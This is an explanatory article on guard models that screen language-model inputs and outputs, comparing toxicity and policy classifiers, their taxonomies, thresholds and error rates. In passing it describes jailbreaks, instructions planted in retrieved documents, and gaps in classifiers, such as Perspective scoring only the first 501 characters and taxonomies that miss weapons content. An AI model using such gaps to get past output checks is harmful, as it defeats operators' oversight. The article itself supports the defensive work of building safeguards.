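# Guard models for language-model outputs: toxicity classifiers, policy classifiers and their independence from the model they check

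## What a guard model is and where it sits

A guard model is a separate classifier that checks whether a language model's input or output breaks a set of rules. The language model being checked is called the base model. Some guard models, called toxicity classifiers, score text for general categories of harm, such as violence or hate speech. Others, called policy classifiers, check text against rules written for one domain, product or operator, such as a bank's ban on investment advice from its assistant.

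*HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026), Astroware AI's technical report on its small open guard model, states that most production deployments of language models now have guard models on both the input and output sides. This is a vendor's estimate, though OpenAI and Anthropic both describe such classifiers in their own systems. Operators who install a guard model on the output side expect it to stop harmful answers that the base model failed to withhold. Whether they are right to expect this depends largely on what the guard model takes into account and how often it is wrong.

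### From prompt to released answer

Suppose someone asks a company's assistant which garden pesticides are dangerous to people. The prompt first goes to an input check, which decides whether the request may enter the system. *SAFESHIELD* (Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary, 2026), a design for safeguards around small language models, calls this decision "admission". Its input check immediately admits any request that matches a list of harmless patterns. Any other request must pass both a set of rules for known harmful phrasings and a small classifier that detects attempts to manipulate the model. The check correctly admits the pesticide question.

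The base model then writes its answer, and this is the first stage at which a harmful answer can be stopped. Developers train base models to decline certain requests, and a refusal is the model's own decision to decline. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a base model to answer a request it was trained to refuse. Refusals can also fail without an attacker. Lenin and colleagues describe a harmless question about pesticide toxicity whose answer turns, several paragraphs in, into a synthesis route. No input check could have caught this, because the prompt was harmless. Nor could a check of the user's prompt catch instructions that a third party may have planted in web pages or documents that an assistant retrieves while it works.

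The output check is the second place to stop an answer. Zhou and colleagues call the decision whether to let an answer through "release". Every deployment makes this decision, even if nobody designed it, because a system without a release check in effect releases everything. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), which describes a defence for AI agents (language models that act through software tools), treats the output check as the final enforcement point before the answer reaches the user. According to the paper, the check may block a violating answer even when an attack has already influenced the agent.

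The application around a guard model decides what to do with its verdict. It can cut the answer off, replace the remainder with safe text, or let the answer finish and send it to a reviewer. Most chat products show an answer while the base model is still writing it, so a verdict on the finished text may arrive after the user has read the harmful part. Holding the whole answer back avoids this but makes the user wait. Lenin and colleagues therefore score the answer token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one) and stop it midway if necessary. With this method, the guard model may stop an answer that would have stayed harmless, or it may act only after harmful text is on the screen.

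OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a commercial version of this arrangement, with three layers of safeguards for the Astra model: trained refusals, system-level safety classifiers and offline detection. On OpenAI's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The other layers exist for requests like the remaining 8.5%. Because the tests are jailbreak attempts that OpenAI selected, the results don't show how often refusals fail in ordinary use.

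Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 illustrates that the guard is separate from the base model. The two products have identical weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. Fable 5.1, the version for general use, has additional safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of them for vetted users. Any difference in what the two will deliver must therefore come from outside the weights. Anthropic says Fable 5.1's classifiers will continue to block some benign uses because the company chose a wide safety margin.

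### What the classifier gets to read

An input classifier reads only the user's prompt, an output classifier reads only the base model's answer, and an exchange classifier reads both. Product labels do not always match these definitions. For example, HaloGuard 2.0 is labeled an output guard, but it is an exchange classifier because it takes the prompt as context for every score.

The difference matters because the harm in some answers can't be recognized without the prompt. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a paper from Anthropic, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found such answers when they re-examined an earlier system that paired an input classifier with an output classifier. A classifier that saw only the answer could not detect the harm. They replaced the pair with a single exchange classifier, which first judges the prompt alone, then judges the answer in the context of the whole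 conversation as each batch of tokens is added. It used about 50% more compute than the pair because a larger model had to read every answer.

Zhou and colleagues also measured the value of context. Their output check compares an answer with the documents the assistant retrieved before writing it. When they withheld those documents and left the checking mechanism unchanged, the share of correct release decisions fell from 96.0% to 69.5%.

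### Users ask, models supply

Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) argue in *Llama Guard*, Meta's paper on the guard model of that name, that judging a user's prompt and judging the assistant's response are distinct tasks, because users generally ask for information and the assistant typically provides it. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) defines prompt moderation as deciding whether the user's request is unsafe, and response moderation as deciding whether the response is unsafe given the prompt.

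The label for a request and the label for its answer can differ. A request for arson techniques is harmful, but Lenin and colleagues note that the answer may be safe if it is a refusal or an account of how investigators examine fires. An innocuous request can also draw a harmful answer from a base model that supplies more than the user asked for. An answer that opens with an apology and a refusal but then gives the procedure is still unsafe.

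The training sets behind these guard models give some idea of how often a prompt and its answer differ in safety. In the first corpus that Lenin and colleagues built, 264,059 answers respond to harmful prompts, but only 144,721 answers in the entire corpus are unsafe, so at least 45% of the answers to harmful prompts must be safe. Inan and colleagues had experts label 13,997 pairs of prompt and answer. The experts marked 6,769 prompts and 7,447 answers unsafe, so at least 678 unsafe answers followed safe prompts. Both teams deliberately generated a mixture of safe and unsafe answers, so neither number describes real traffic, but both show that a prompt's label doesn't reliably indicate whether the answer is safe.

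A guard model placed at the output can nevertheless learn to judge the prompt instead of the answer, which makes it, in effect, a second input check. Lenin and colleagues tested for this with pairs of answers to the same prompt, one safe and one unsafe. A guard model trained on conventional data handled only 13.9% of the pairs correctly. In such data, nearly every harmful answer is harmful from its first token, and a classifier can do well in training by judging the prompt and ignoring the answer.

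### Scores, thresholds and errors

Most guard models produce a score between 0 and 1, and the system acts when the score reaches a threshold the operator chose. The table shows invented scores for ten answers, four of which actually violate the rules. Lenin and colleagues single out legitimate text like the nurse's question and the historical summary as hard to classify, because it shares its topic and vocabulary with harmful text.

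| Answer | Truly violates? | Score | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encouragement of self-harm | Yes | 0.97 | Flag | Flag |
| Abuse of an ethnic group | Yes | 0.92 | Flag | Flag |
| Overdose thresholds, explained to a nurse | No | 0.81 | Flag | Pass |
| Help with planning a burglary | Yes | 0.74 | Flag | Pass |
| Summary of chemical attacks in the First World War | No | 0.58 | Flag | Pass |
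| Threat in polite wording | Yes | 0.43 | Pass | Pass |
| Refusal of a request about arson | No | 0.31 | Pass | Pass |
| Advice to "kill the lights" before a film | No | 0.16 | Pass | Pass |
| Explanation of photosynthesis | No | 0.03 | Pass | Pass |
| Birthday invitation | No | 0.01 | Pass | Pass |

Recall is the share of truly violating texts that the classifier flags. At a threshold of 0.5 it flags three of the four, so recall is 0.75. Precision is the share of flagged texts that truly violate: three of five, or 0.60. The false-positive rate is the share of acceptable texts that the classifier wrongly flags, here two of six, or 0.33. F1 combines precision and recall into one number, their harmonic mean:

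F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / 1.35 = 0.67

At a threshold of 0.9, the classifier flags only the top two answers. Precision rises to 1 and the false-positive rate drops to 0, while recall falls to 0.50. F1 is again 0.67, so a system that blocks the nurse and the history student has the same F1 as one that lets half of the harmful answers through. A guard model's F1 is therefore a poor guide to how it will behave in a product unless precision, recall and the false-positive rate are reported with it.

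The score is not necessarily a probability of harm, either. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) examined Perspective API, a free service for scoring toxic comments from Jigsaw, a unit of Google. It found that the score did not match the severity of a text, the prevalence of toxic text, or the share of human raters who would object. Jigsaw had normalised the score against a collection in which exactly half the texts were toxic, a proportion that no real stream of comments resembles. Operators therefore do better to set a threshold by its consequences. Cunningham and colleagues set theirs so that the classifier would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chats with language models.

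### From comment moderation to guard models

Perspective was also the first in the line of tools that led to guard models. It opened in 2017, after a collaboration between Jigsaw and Wikimedia. That June, The New York Times announced that the tool would let it open comments on most of its articles by the end of the year, according to the trade publication OODA Loop. By 2021, Perspective was processing about 500 million requests a day. Language-model researchers adopted it too. Among 223 papers that used the service, Hartmann and colleagues count 29 that used it to filter training text and 61 that used it to evaluate language models.

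Reusing such a tool as a live check on a base model was the obvious next step, and Inan and colleagues call it a reasonable starting point. They then give four reasons why Perspective and the comparable services of OpenAI and Microsoft fell short:

- None of them distinguished the risks that a user poses from the risks that the assistant poses.
- Each enforced one fixed policy, so an operator could not adapt it to new rules.
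- Each was available only through an API, that is, as a remote service, so nobody outside could train it further for a particular use.
- All of them relied on small conventional transformers (the type of neural network that also underlies language models), with less capability than a large language model.

Llama Guard is a language model with 7 billion parameters, and Meta released its weights. Its input includes a taxonomy that lists and defines the categories it can report. Changing the wording of its instructions switches it from judging prompts to judging answers.

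The matched pairs above suggest that the first reason has held up best. The fourth looks weaker than it did in 2023, because HaloGuard 2.0 has only 0.8 billion parameters and its developers report that it matches the strongest guard models that judge finished answers, which are five to ten times its size. Hartmann and colleagues add a reason that is not on Meta's list. Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit missing from its published documentation. That may be enough for a comment, but Perspective would not have scored the harmful part of the pesticide answer, which came after several paragraphs.

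Inan and colleagues also compared the tools on their own test prompts, with every threshold at 0.5. Perspective had a precision of 0.82 but a recall of only 0.22, OpenAI's service scored 0.87 and 0.25, and Llama Guard scored 0.88 and 0.86. Much of that gap reflects a difference in rules, because the test set followed Llama Guard's taxonomy, which includes criminal planning and illegal weapons, and Perspective has no such categories. On OpenAI's own dataset, OpenAI's service scored 0.856, Llama Guard 0.847 and Perspective 0.787 on a measure that summarises precision and recall across all thresholds. The comparison shows that comment tools missed most of what an assistant's operator wanted to catch, but it is much weaker evidence that they performed badly at the task they were built for.

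Perspective remains in service until 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes the closure to evolving AI capabilities and lower demand for a standalone tool of this kind. Jigsaw offers no direct help with migration, and it stopped taking requests for access or larger quotas after February 2026.

No single service has replaced Perspective. Some users are moving to general language models. In the thread *Discourse Google Perspective API*, on the support forum for the discussion software Discourse, the advice to people who relied on the Perspective plugin is to combine such a model with automated rules. OpenAI runs a free moderation endpoint for text and images. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of safeguards that operate while a model is in use, also lists OpenAI's toolkit for building agents, which lets developers add input, output and tool checks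 but leaves the rules to them.

Hartmann and colleagues find that none of the available classifiers is adequate for measurement. OpenAI can change the model behind its endpoint without changing the name developers use to call it. Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma let the operator define harm, which is an advantage for a product but means that two operators' scores may measure different things. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on data that Jigsaw published for its own competitions, so Jigsaw's idea of toxicity will remain in use after Jigsaw's service closes.

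## Toxicity classifiers: violence, self-harm, sexual content and hate speech

Most published taxonomies for toxicity classifiers include violence, self-harm, sexual content and hate speech, under these or similar names. The definitions vary considerably, so one classifier can flag an answer that another passes, even when both apply their own rules correctly.

Toxicity classifiers vary in large part because developers disagree about whether depicting, endorsing or enabling a harmful act should count as a violation. A novel with an arson scene depicts the crime, a post that praises the arsonist endorses it, and directions for burning down a particular building enable it. Some developers also apply different rules to different categories of harm.

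### Violence

OpenAI's current moderation guide defines violence as content that depicts death, violence or physical injury, with a subcategory for graphic detail. Help with violent crimes falls under a separate category, "illicit/violent", and threats fall under harassment or hate, depending on the target.

Inan and colleagues defined violence more narrowly for the original Llama Guard, limiting the category to statements that encourage violence or could help people plan or take part in it. Llama Guard 3 and 4 follow a taxonomy from MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks. Meta's *Llama-Guard-3-8B*, the documentation for the third version, says the violent crimes category covers answers that "enable, encourage, or endorse" crimes such as terrorism, assault and animal abuse. Neither definition mentions depictions of violence, but the Qwen Team at Alibaba includes both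 instructions and depictions in the violence category of its guard models, described in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025).

Suppose an assistant writes a chapter of a war novel for one user and, for another, a note warning a neighbour that he will be beaten if he calls the police again. OpenAI's definitions cover the chapter as violence and the note as threatening harassment, so an operator has to look at the category to tell them apart. The sample result in OpenAI's guide is for a frame from a war film, which scores above 0.8 for violence. Under the MLCommons definitions, the chapter passes and the note is a violation. The note falls under non-violent crimes, which include threats and intimidation, so an operator who checked only for violent crimes would miss it.

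Microsoft's Foundry platform gives each category four severity levels: safe, low, medium and high. Violent scenes in fiction are rated low if they don't glorify the violence, and threats are rated medium. A filter set to medium therefore allows those scenes and blocks the threats, which is probably what most operators want.

The same setting works badly for a history tutor. Microsoft also rates references to genocide as medium, even when they don't endorse it, and gives instructions for killing someone the same rating. An operator therefore can't set a threshold that allows a lesson on the Holocaust but blocks advice on murder. Microsoft suggests that operators with educational, medical or creative content consider a custom policy, which the next section covers.

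### Self-harm

Most definitions of self-harm cover suicide, self-injury and eating disorders, and count encouragement and instructions as violations. OpenAI also includes depictions, and has separate subcategories for instructions and for intent, where the speaker is harming themselves or plans to. The intent subcategory applies mainly to users' messages, and blocking such a message would be a poor response because the user may need help.

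Microsoft's severity scale is hard to apply to some messages about self-harm. Its example of low severity is a message from a bereaved person who describes thoughts of self-harm and asks for advice. The scale also rates instructions for drastic weight loss as low, although following them could injure a reader. It rates personal experiences of self-harm as low but wishes and personal experiences concerning suicide as medium, and it isn't obvious how a classifier should separate the two.

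A reply to a suicidal message is even harder to classify than the message itself. Suppose a user says that he no longer wants to live. The assistant replies kindly, asks what has happened and urges him to talk to someone he trusts, but names no helpline or other service. The reply doesn't encourage suicide or make it easier, but it violates the original Llama Guard's rules. When a person expresses an intent to harm themselves, Inan and colleagues count any response without links to suitable health resources as inappropriate, "even if entirely supportive", so the same reply would pass if it included such a link.

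This rule penalises an omission, whereas the rest of the taxonomy concerns what a text contains. To apply it, a classifier has to read the user's message as well as the answer, as Llama Guard does. The rule has a sensible purpose, but blocking the reply would remove the support without supplying the link, so adding a helpline would serve the user better. *Bielik Guard* (Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of small Polish classifiers similarly designed so that a self-harm flag leads to support resources, with or without a block.

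It is also unclear how well Llama Guard could have learned the rule. Meta's experts put only 96 of their nearly 14,000 labelled answers under suicide and self-harm, and Meta used a quarter of the whole dataset for testing. The definition in Llama Guard 3 and 4 drops the rule. It covers answers that enable, encourage or endorse self-harm, so the definition as written allows the supportive reply.

### Sexual content

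Definitions of sexual content usually depend on purpose and explicitness. OpenAI's definition covers text that is meant to arouse sexual excitement or that promotes sexual services, but exempts sex education and wellness. The MLCommons category covers answers that contain erotica. Both taxonomies cover an erotic story but not a lesson on contraception, though the two may name the same parts of the body.

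Microsoft grades sexual content by severity. Sexual terms used in education or medicine are safe, explicit descriptions of arousal are medium, and detailed descriptions of sexual activity are high. The boundary between safe and low is less clear, because Microsoft lists medicine as a safe context but puts medical diagnoses and prescriptions under low. A doctor's explanation of a sexual problem could therefore get either grade, and an operator who filters out content graded low or higher may block it.

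The definition of sexual content in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* is the broadest, because it covers any sexual references or descriptions that feature individuals, with no exemption for education. Read literally, it includes a lesson that describes how a couple should use a condom. The model may well pass such a lesson, because a trained classifier's behaviour depends on its training examples as well as the wording of its rules. An operator would have to test the model to find out.

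The line between depicting and enabling moves within this category too. MLCommons lists three separate hazards:

- Erotica is a violation simply by being present in the answer.
- Sex-related crimes, such as trafficking and assault, require an answer that enables, encourages or endorses them. A factual account of an assault trial is acceptable.
- For the sexual abuse of children, an answer that describes the abuse is already a violation, with no exception stated for news or court reporting.

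The last definition is strict, presumably because its developers consider missing such material far worse than blocking a legitimate report. OpenAI's corresponding subcategory covers sexual content that includes a person under 18. It builds on the general definition of sexual content, which exempts education, so it leaves more room to allow a text that warns parents about abuse.

### Hate speech

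Hate speech attacks or demeans people because of a protected characteristic, such as race, religion, disability or sexual orientation. OpenAI, for example, classes hateful content about chess players as harassment instead, because they are not a protected group. The list of characteristics varies a little, and MLCommons includes serious disease.

Some developers put hate and abuse in the same category. Microsoft's "hate and fairness" category includes bullying and remarks about body size, and its example of low severity is an insult that doesn't refer to any group. Qwen3Guard has no separate hate category. It puts hate speech under "unethical acts", which also includes insults, stereotypes, defamation and extremism, so you can't tell from a flag alone whether the text is rude or extremist propaganda.

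Violent text describes or assists an act that happens elsewhere, whereas a slur is itself the harmful act when it is aimed at someone and a depiction when it is quoted. Suppose one answer quotes a slur from a 1930s newspaper to explain the prejudice of the period, and another uses the slur against the user's colleague. Inan and colleagues classify statements that "contain slurs" as inappropriate, which, read literally, covers both answers. The MLCommons definition covers only answers that demean or dehumanise people, so the newspaper quotation passes. Microsoft's scale also separates the two well. It rates slurs quoted directly in research, dictionaries or media as low and offensive language that targets a person or group as high, so a threshold at medium falls between them.

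A classifier may still fail to draw the distinction its developers intended. Hartmann and colleagues collect several such failures from studies of Perspective. The tool labelled counterspeech (replies that argue against hate) as hateful and missed implicit hate, which a reader recognises only with background knowledge. In Jigsaw's own early tests, the sentence "I am a gay man" scored as toxic merely because it named an identity. Perspective scored short texts without the speaker, target or conversation, which are often needed to distinguish a quotation or a joke between friends from an attack.

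Stepanov and Smechov (2026), in *Opir*, try to correct for this by giving harmless uses their own labels. Of the 854 detailed labels in their taxonomy, 24 belong to a "safe and benign" branch that includes counterspeech and harm prevention, so the classifier can learn what an acceptable text about hate looks like. They still list counterspeech and quoted harmful content among the texts whose correct label depends on the policy, and they don't claim to have solved the problem.

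Published accuracy figures suggest that hate is harder to classify than sexual content. For the larger of their two models, Wróbel and colleagues report an F1 of 0.915 on sexual content and 0.667 on hate. They attribute the low score to the subjectivity of hate speech and its dependence on context. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports a similar gap in measurements from September 2024, with 0.950 for sexual content and 0.790 for hate on a measure that summarises precision and recall across thresholds. This measure tends to be lower for categories that are rare in the test set, so part of the gap may not come from the difficulty of judging hate.

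### The taxonomies compared

The table shows where each taxonomy places the four categories and what else it covers. The Perspective attributes come from Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*. The Llama Guard 3 and 4 row follows Meta's documentation and NVIDIA's *Llama-Guard-4-12B Overview*, which list the same 14 categories, 13 from MLCommons and one for code interpreter abuse.

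| Taxonomy | Violence | Self-harm | Sexual content | Hate and insults | Other categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective API: 7 attributes | Threat | None | Sexually explicit | Toxicity; severe toxicity; insult; profanity; identity attack | None |
| OpenAI: 13 categories | Violence; graphic violence | Self-harm; intent; instructions | Sexual; sexual content with minors | Hate; threatening hate; harassment; threatening harassment | Illicit; violent illicit |
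| Microsoft: 4 categories, each with 4 severity levels | Violence | Self-harm | Sexual | Hate and fairness | None |
| Original Llama Guard: 6 categories | Violence and hate | Suicide and self-harm | Sexual content | Shares the violence category | Guns and illegal weapons; controlled substances; criminal planning |
| Llama Guard 3 and 4: 14 categories | Violent crimes; indiscriminate weapons | Suicide and self-harm | Sexual content; sex-related crimes; child sexual exploitation | Hate | Non-violent crimes; defamation; specialised advice; privacy; intellectual property; elections; code interpreter abuse |
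| Qwen3Guard: 9 categories, with 3 tiers | Violent | Suicide and self-harm | Sexual content or acts | Unethical acts | Non-violent illegal acts; personal information; politically sensitive topics; copyright; jailbreak (prompts only) |

Five of Perspective's seven attributes cover abusive language, and none covers self-harm. In the later taxonomies, more of the categories cover crime, weapons and other things that an assistant might help a user with. Llama Guard 3 and 4 have no category for insults or profanity, so an operator who wants a polite assistant has to check for these another way.

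Applying some of the newer categories requires more than reading the text. Under the MLCommons definition, defamation must be verifiably false, which a classifier can't establish from the answer alone. Meta advises operators who are highly sensitive to errors involving defamation, intellectual property or elections to use more complex systems. Wróbel and colleagues left out disinformation and copyright for a similar reason. The specialised advice category, which covers financial, medical and legal advice, is closer to a rule for a particular product than to a general harm.

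The differences also make the classifiers hard to rank, as Meta's comparison of Llama Guard with Perspective showed. NVIDIA's documentation for Llama Guard 4 omits comparisons with competitors because their policies differ from Meta's.

Longer lists have a further cost. When a classifier returns one score per category, the usual way to get a single verdict is to take the highest. Inan and colleagues write this as

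overall score = max(score for category 1, ..., score for category n)

Adding a category can raise this maximum but never lower it. Unless the operator also raises the threshold, the classifier will therefore produce at least as many flags, including false ones. An operator is better off ignoring the score for any category the product doesn't need.

### Probability and severity

A classifier's score usually expresses how likely a text is to violate a rule, not how severe the violation would be. OpenAI describes its category scores as the model's confidence that the content belongs to the category. Llama Guard 3 writes its verdict as text, and Meta uses the probability of the first token as the score for "unsafe". According to Perspective's documentation, as quoted in a GitHub question, a score of 0.8 for "You are an idiot" means that eight out of ten people would perceive the comment as toxic,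 but Hartmann and colleagues dispute that Perspective's scores correspond to such shares.

A small invented example shows why the difference matters. A classifier gives a mild insult a score of 0.99 and gives 0.30 to an answer that may contain a working recipe for a weapon. A threshold of 0.5 blocks the insult and releases the recipe. Suppose the operator puts the harm of releasing an insult at 1 and the harm of releasing a real recipe at 1,000. The expected harm of release is the probability of a violation multiplied by its harm:

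- insult: 0.99 × 1 = 0.99
- recipe: 0.30 × 1,000 = 300

The operator should be far more worried about the second text, even though the classifier is less sure of it. Separate thresholds for each category partly fix this, because an operator can act on a low score for weapons and only on a high score for harassment. They don't help within a category. Harassment ranges from a sneer to a sustained campaign, and a high score doesn't show which of these the classifier has found.

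Microsoft's four named levels grade severity. They are based on a finer scale from 0 to 7, which the service can reduce to 0, 2, 4 and 6 by merging neighbouring values, according to Microsoft's *Harm categories in Azure AI Content Safety*. A grade indicates how severe the content is, which a probability doesn't, but it doesn't indicate how confident the classifier was. Operators could misread the threshold settings, because Microsoft's documentation calls a threshold of low the "least restrictive" even though it flags everything from low upward and so blocks more than any other active setting.

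Qwen3Guard classifies texts as safe, controversial or unsafe. A text is controversial if it would count as harmful in some contexts or applications but not in others. By this definition, a controversial text isn't necessarily moderately harmful, although the Qwen Team presents the three tiers as levels of severity.

The way the team produced the labels supports the second reading. Few examples in the training data carried a controversial label, so the team had to create them:

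1. It split the training data into two halves.
2. On the first half it trained two models with different proportions of safe and unsafe examples. This made one model strict and the other lenient.
3. Both models then labelled the second half. Where their verdicts conflicted, the team marked the text as controversial.
4. It repeated the procedure with the halves exchanged.

A controversial text is therefore one whose label changes when the training mixture changes. It lies near the boundary between safe and unsafe, but the procedure doesn't measure how much harm it could do. An ambiguous answer about explosives might be labeled controversial, while a clear but minor insult might be labeled unsafe. The tier is best understood as a sign of doubt about the rule, and an operator who treats it as "mildly harmful" may release seriously harmful text.

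Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label lets the operator move the line between safe and unsafe without retraining the model. Strict mode counts controversial texts as unsafe, and loose mode counts them as safe. The Qwen Team tested both modes on several public collections of labelled prompts. For the smallest model, switching from strict to loose raised F1 from 65.1 to 77.7 on ToxicChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, and lowered it from 90.8 to 76.9 on NVIDIA's Aegis collection. The model's judgements were the same in both modes, so the people who labelled the two collections had evidently drawn the line in different places.

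The choice of mode mattered much less on the base model's answers than on requests. Across seven collections of answers, the smallest model's F1 never differed between modes by more than 2.4 points. This may be because a request often leaves the user's purpose unclear, while an answer shows what the assistant supplied. Qwen3Guard's headline averages need some caution because the team used whichever mode did better on each collection, whereas an operator has to choose one before seeing the traffic.

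### Rudeness and danger

"Toxic" originally had a narrower meaning in this field than it has in "toxicity classifier". Perspective defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to drive someone out of a discussion. Google Cloud's *Moderate text* also uses "toxic" for rude, disrespectful or unreasonable content and lists violent and sexual content separately. In Stepanov and Smechov's taxonomy, toxicity is one of 16 top-level categories, alongside violence, self-harm and sexual content.

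Perspective defines toxicity partly by a comment's effect on other people in a conversation, and this definition is open to challenge even for conversations. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing toxic posts from social media feeds reduced the time people spent on the feeds, so toxic posts evidently keep some readers there longer. They also found that Jigsaw's annotators could label a comment toxic for rudeness alone or for its expected effect alone, although the published definition requires both.

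An assistant's answer can be dangerous without being rude. For example, a polite answer that gives clear steps for making a chemical weapon fits none of Perspective's attributes, because it contains no insult, profanity, threat or attack on anyone's identity. The MLCommons taxonomy covers it under indiscriminate weapons, and OpenAI's covers it under violent illicit advice.

In the opposite case, a user asks for a merciless comic review of his cooking, and the model swears at length about his burnt rice. Perspective's insult and profanity attributes both apply. The answer enables no harm, and it violates none of the MLCommons definitions, because it demeans nobody for a protected characteristic. It might still fall under OpenAI's harassment category or Qwen3Guard's "unethical acts". Wróbel and colleagues put vulgar language in a separate category from hate and crime, so an operator can allow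 swearing without loosening the other checks.

For a guard model that checks outputs, catching polite but dangerous answers is more important than catching rude ones. Developers train base models to be courteous, and a model that has been persuaded not to refuse will probably describe a weapon in the same helpful tone that it uses for a recipe, leaving few signs for a classifier trained to detect hostility. Stepanov and Smechov cite a 2023 study by Lin and colleagues, who found that toxicity classifiers trained on social media were much less accurate on conversations between users and chatbots. Perspective did poorly even on some human writing. Hartmann and colleagues report that its F1 for incivility in tweets by members of the US Congress did not exceed 0.33 at any threshold.

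Toxicity classifiers make mistakes. OpenAI warns that a model's refusal may trigger a flag if it mentions the harmful content requested. The company advises developers to use the scores as signals for their own policy rather than block output automatically.

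## Policy classifiers: rules written for one domain or product

A policy classifier can run on the same kind of network as a toxicity classifier and check the same answers. The difference lies in its rules, which belong to one domain, product or operator. The two kinds of rules differ in four ways:

| | Toxicity classifier | Policy classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Author of the rules | The classifier's developer, or an industry body such as MLCommons | The operator of the product, sometimes on a regulator's instructions |
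| Forbidden text | Usually harmful wherever it appears | Often harmless in itself |
| Influence of the deployment on the verdict | Small | Large |
| Changes to the rules | Usually come with a new version of the classifier | Follow changes in the product, its audience or the law |

*LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026), a paper on guard models that read written policies, gives some typical rules. A human-resources chatbot must prohibit hiring discrimination, a financial adviser must include the disclaimers that regulators require, and an educational platform must filter out material unsuitable for its pupils' age. Unlike hiring discrimination, which is wrong anywhere, a missing disclaimer matters only where a regulator requires one.

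### One answer in several products

Suppose a customer asks a bank's assistant what to do with his savings, and the assistant tells him that, at his age, he should put most of them into a particular share fund. The answer is polite and may be good advice. The Perspective, Microsoft and OpenAI classifiers should pass it because it fits none of their categories. If the bank forbids its assistant from giving personal investment advice, a policy classifier that applies this rule should flag the answer.

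Llama Guard 3 and 4 might flag the answer too, because their taxonomy has a category for specialised advice. Flagging it would be correct at this bank but wrong at a firm whose assistant may lawfully give advice. The category is also less precise than the bank's rule, which probably lets the assistant explain what a share fund is and what it costs.

*Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026), Mistral AI's technical report on its guard model of the same name, points out that content can be appropriate on a cybersecurity research tool and deeply harmful on a mental health support platform, and that most guard models give it the same label on both. An explanation of how attackers exploit a known software flaw would be appropriate on the research tool. "Deeply harmful" seems too strong for it on the mental health platform, which would more likely forbid it because it has nothing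 to do with the service. A toxicity classifier can't return the verdict each operator wants, because the explanation is identical on both products and the classifier's input doesn't include which product it came from.

The verdict can also depend on the audience. In *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models*, a paper from the games platform Roblox, Nandwana, Lim and colleagues (2025) note that dating content may be acceptable in a product for adults but not in one for users under 18.

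Small differences in a rule's wording can change whether an AI agent has violated it. *AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that attempts an operation and fails. This violates a rule against attempting the operation but not a rule against completing it. A general idea of harm is not enough for a classifier to determine which of the two rules the operator wrote.

Operators' rules can also be long. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, counted the words in the moderation policies of four social media companies. Bluesky's had 3,014 and Meta's had 26,298.

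### What a toxicity score leaves out

Tests of the original Llama Guard suggest that a general toxicity score may not always rise when an answer breaks a serious rule for which the classifier has no category. Inan and colleagues compared Llama Guard with OpenAI's moderation service and Perspective on six kinds of harm, including two, illegal weapons and controlled substances, for which neither service then had a category.

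To work around the missing categories, the researchers used the service's highest category score for each text. For each harm, they then measured how well this score separated texts containing that harm from acceptable texts, leaving out all others. They used AUPRC, the area under the curve that plots precision against recall as the threshold moves. A perfect classifier scores 1, and one that guesses scores about the share of violations in the test.

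The table gives the results for answers. The column for guessing comes from the label counts in Meta's whole dataset.

| Harm | Guessing | OpenAI | Perspective | Llama Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence and hate | 0.23 | 0.725 | 0.558 | 0.835 |
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.01 | 0.666 | 0.093 | 0.943 |
| Illegal weapons | 0.03 | 0.060 | 0.048 | 0.716 |
| Controlled substances | 0.08 | 0.067 | 0.096 | 0.922 |

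The two comment-moderation tools did little or no better than guessing on weapons and drugs. Lowering the threshold would not have helped, because AUPRC is calculated across all thresholds.

The method favoured these tools in one respect. Llama Guard had to separate each harm from acceptable texts and all other violations, whereas the tools had to separate it only from acceptable texts. Inan and colleagues warn that this could make the tools' results look too good. On the other hand, the test followed Meta's own rules, and Meta had trained Llama Guard on the rest of the same dataset. The weapons test included only about 55 violating answers.

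The results show that a classifier can miss a severe harm that its taxonomy leaves out. They are from 2023, and OpenAI has since added categories for illicit advice, so they aren't evidence that its current service misses content about weapons. A bank's rule on investment advice is even less like anything in those taxonomies.

Newer guard models have the same weakness. Feng and colleagues tested the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard on DynaBench, a collection of conversations labelled under user-written rules. Every conversation it flagged did violate a rule, but it found only 2.25% of the violations, for an F1 of 4.4%. DynaGuard, a model of the same size trained to read such rules, had an F1 of 77.3%.

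### In the weights or in the prompt

An operator can put a policy into a classifier's weights, by training it on examples labelled under that policy, or give it the policy as text along with each answer to be judged. If the policy is in the weights, the verdict depends on the answer alone:

verdict = f(x; θ)

Here x is the answer and θ stands for the weights. If the classifier reads the policy p at run time, the verdict depends on both:

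verdict = f(p, x; θ)

An operator can change a rule by editing the policy p if the classifier takes p as input, but has to retrain the classifier on new labelled examples if the rules are in its weights θ. Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral* gives this as the main reason to choose a classifier that takes its policy as input, because a model with a taxonomy in its weights has to be retrained for every new context.

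Policy readers accept policies in different forms. Shieldstral takes a description of the context and the required strictness, one yes/no question, and the text to judge. The bank could ask, "Does this response recommend a particular investment to the user?" With twenty rules, it would need twenty questions, or one broad question whose answer wouldn't identify the broken rule. AdaGuard, which Feng and colleagues built for agents, reads a list of rules and returns the identifier of each rule the agent violated. Its training policies had between 1 and 100 rules.

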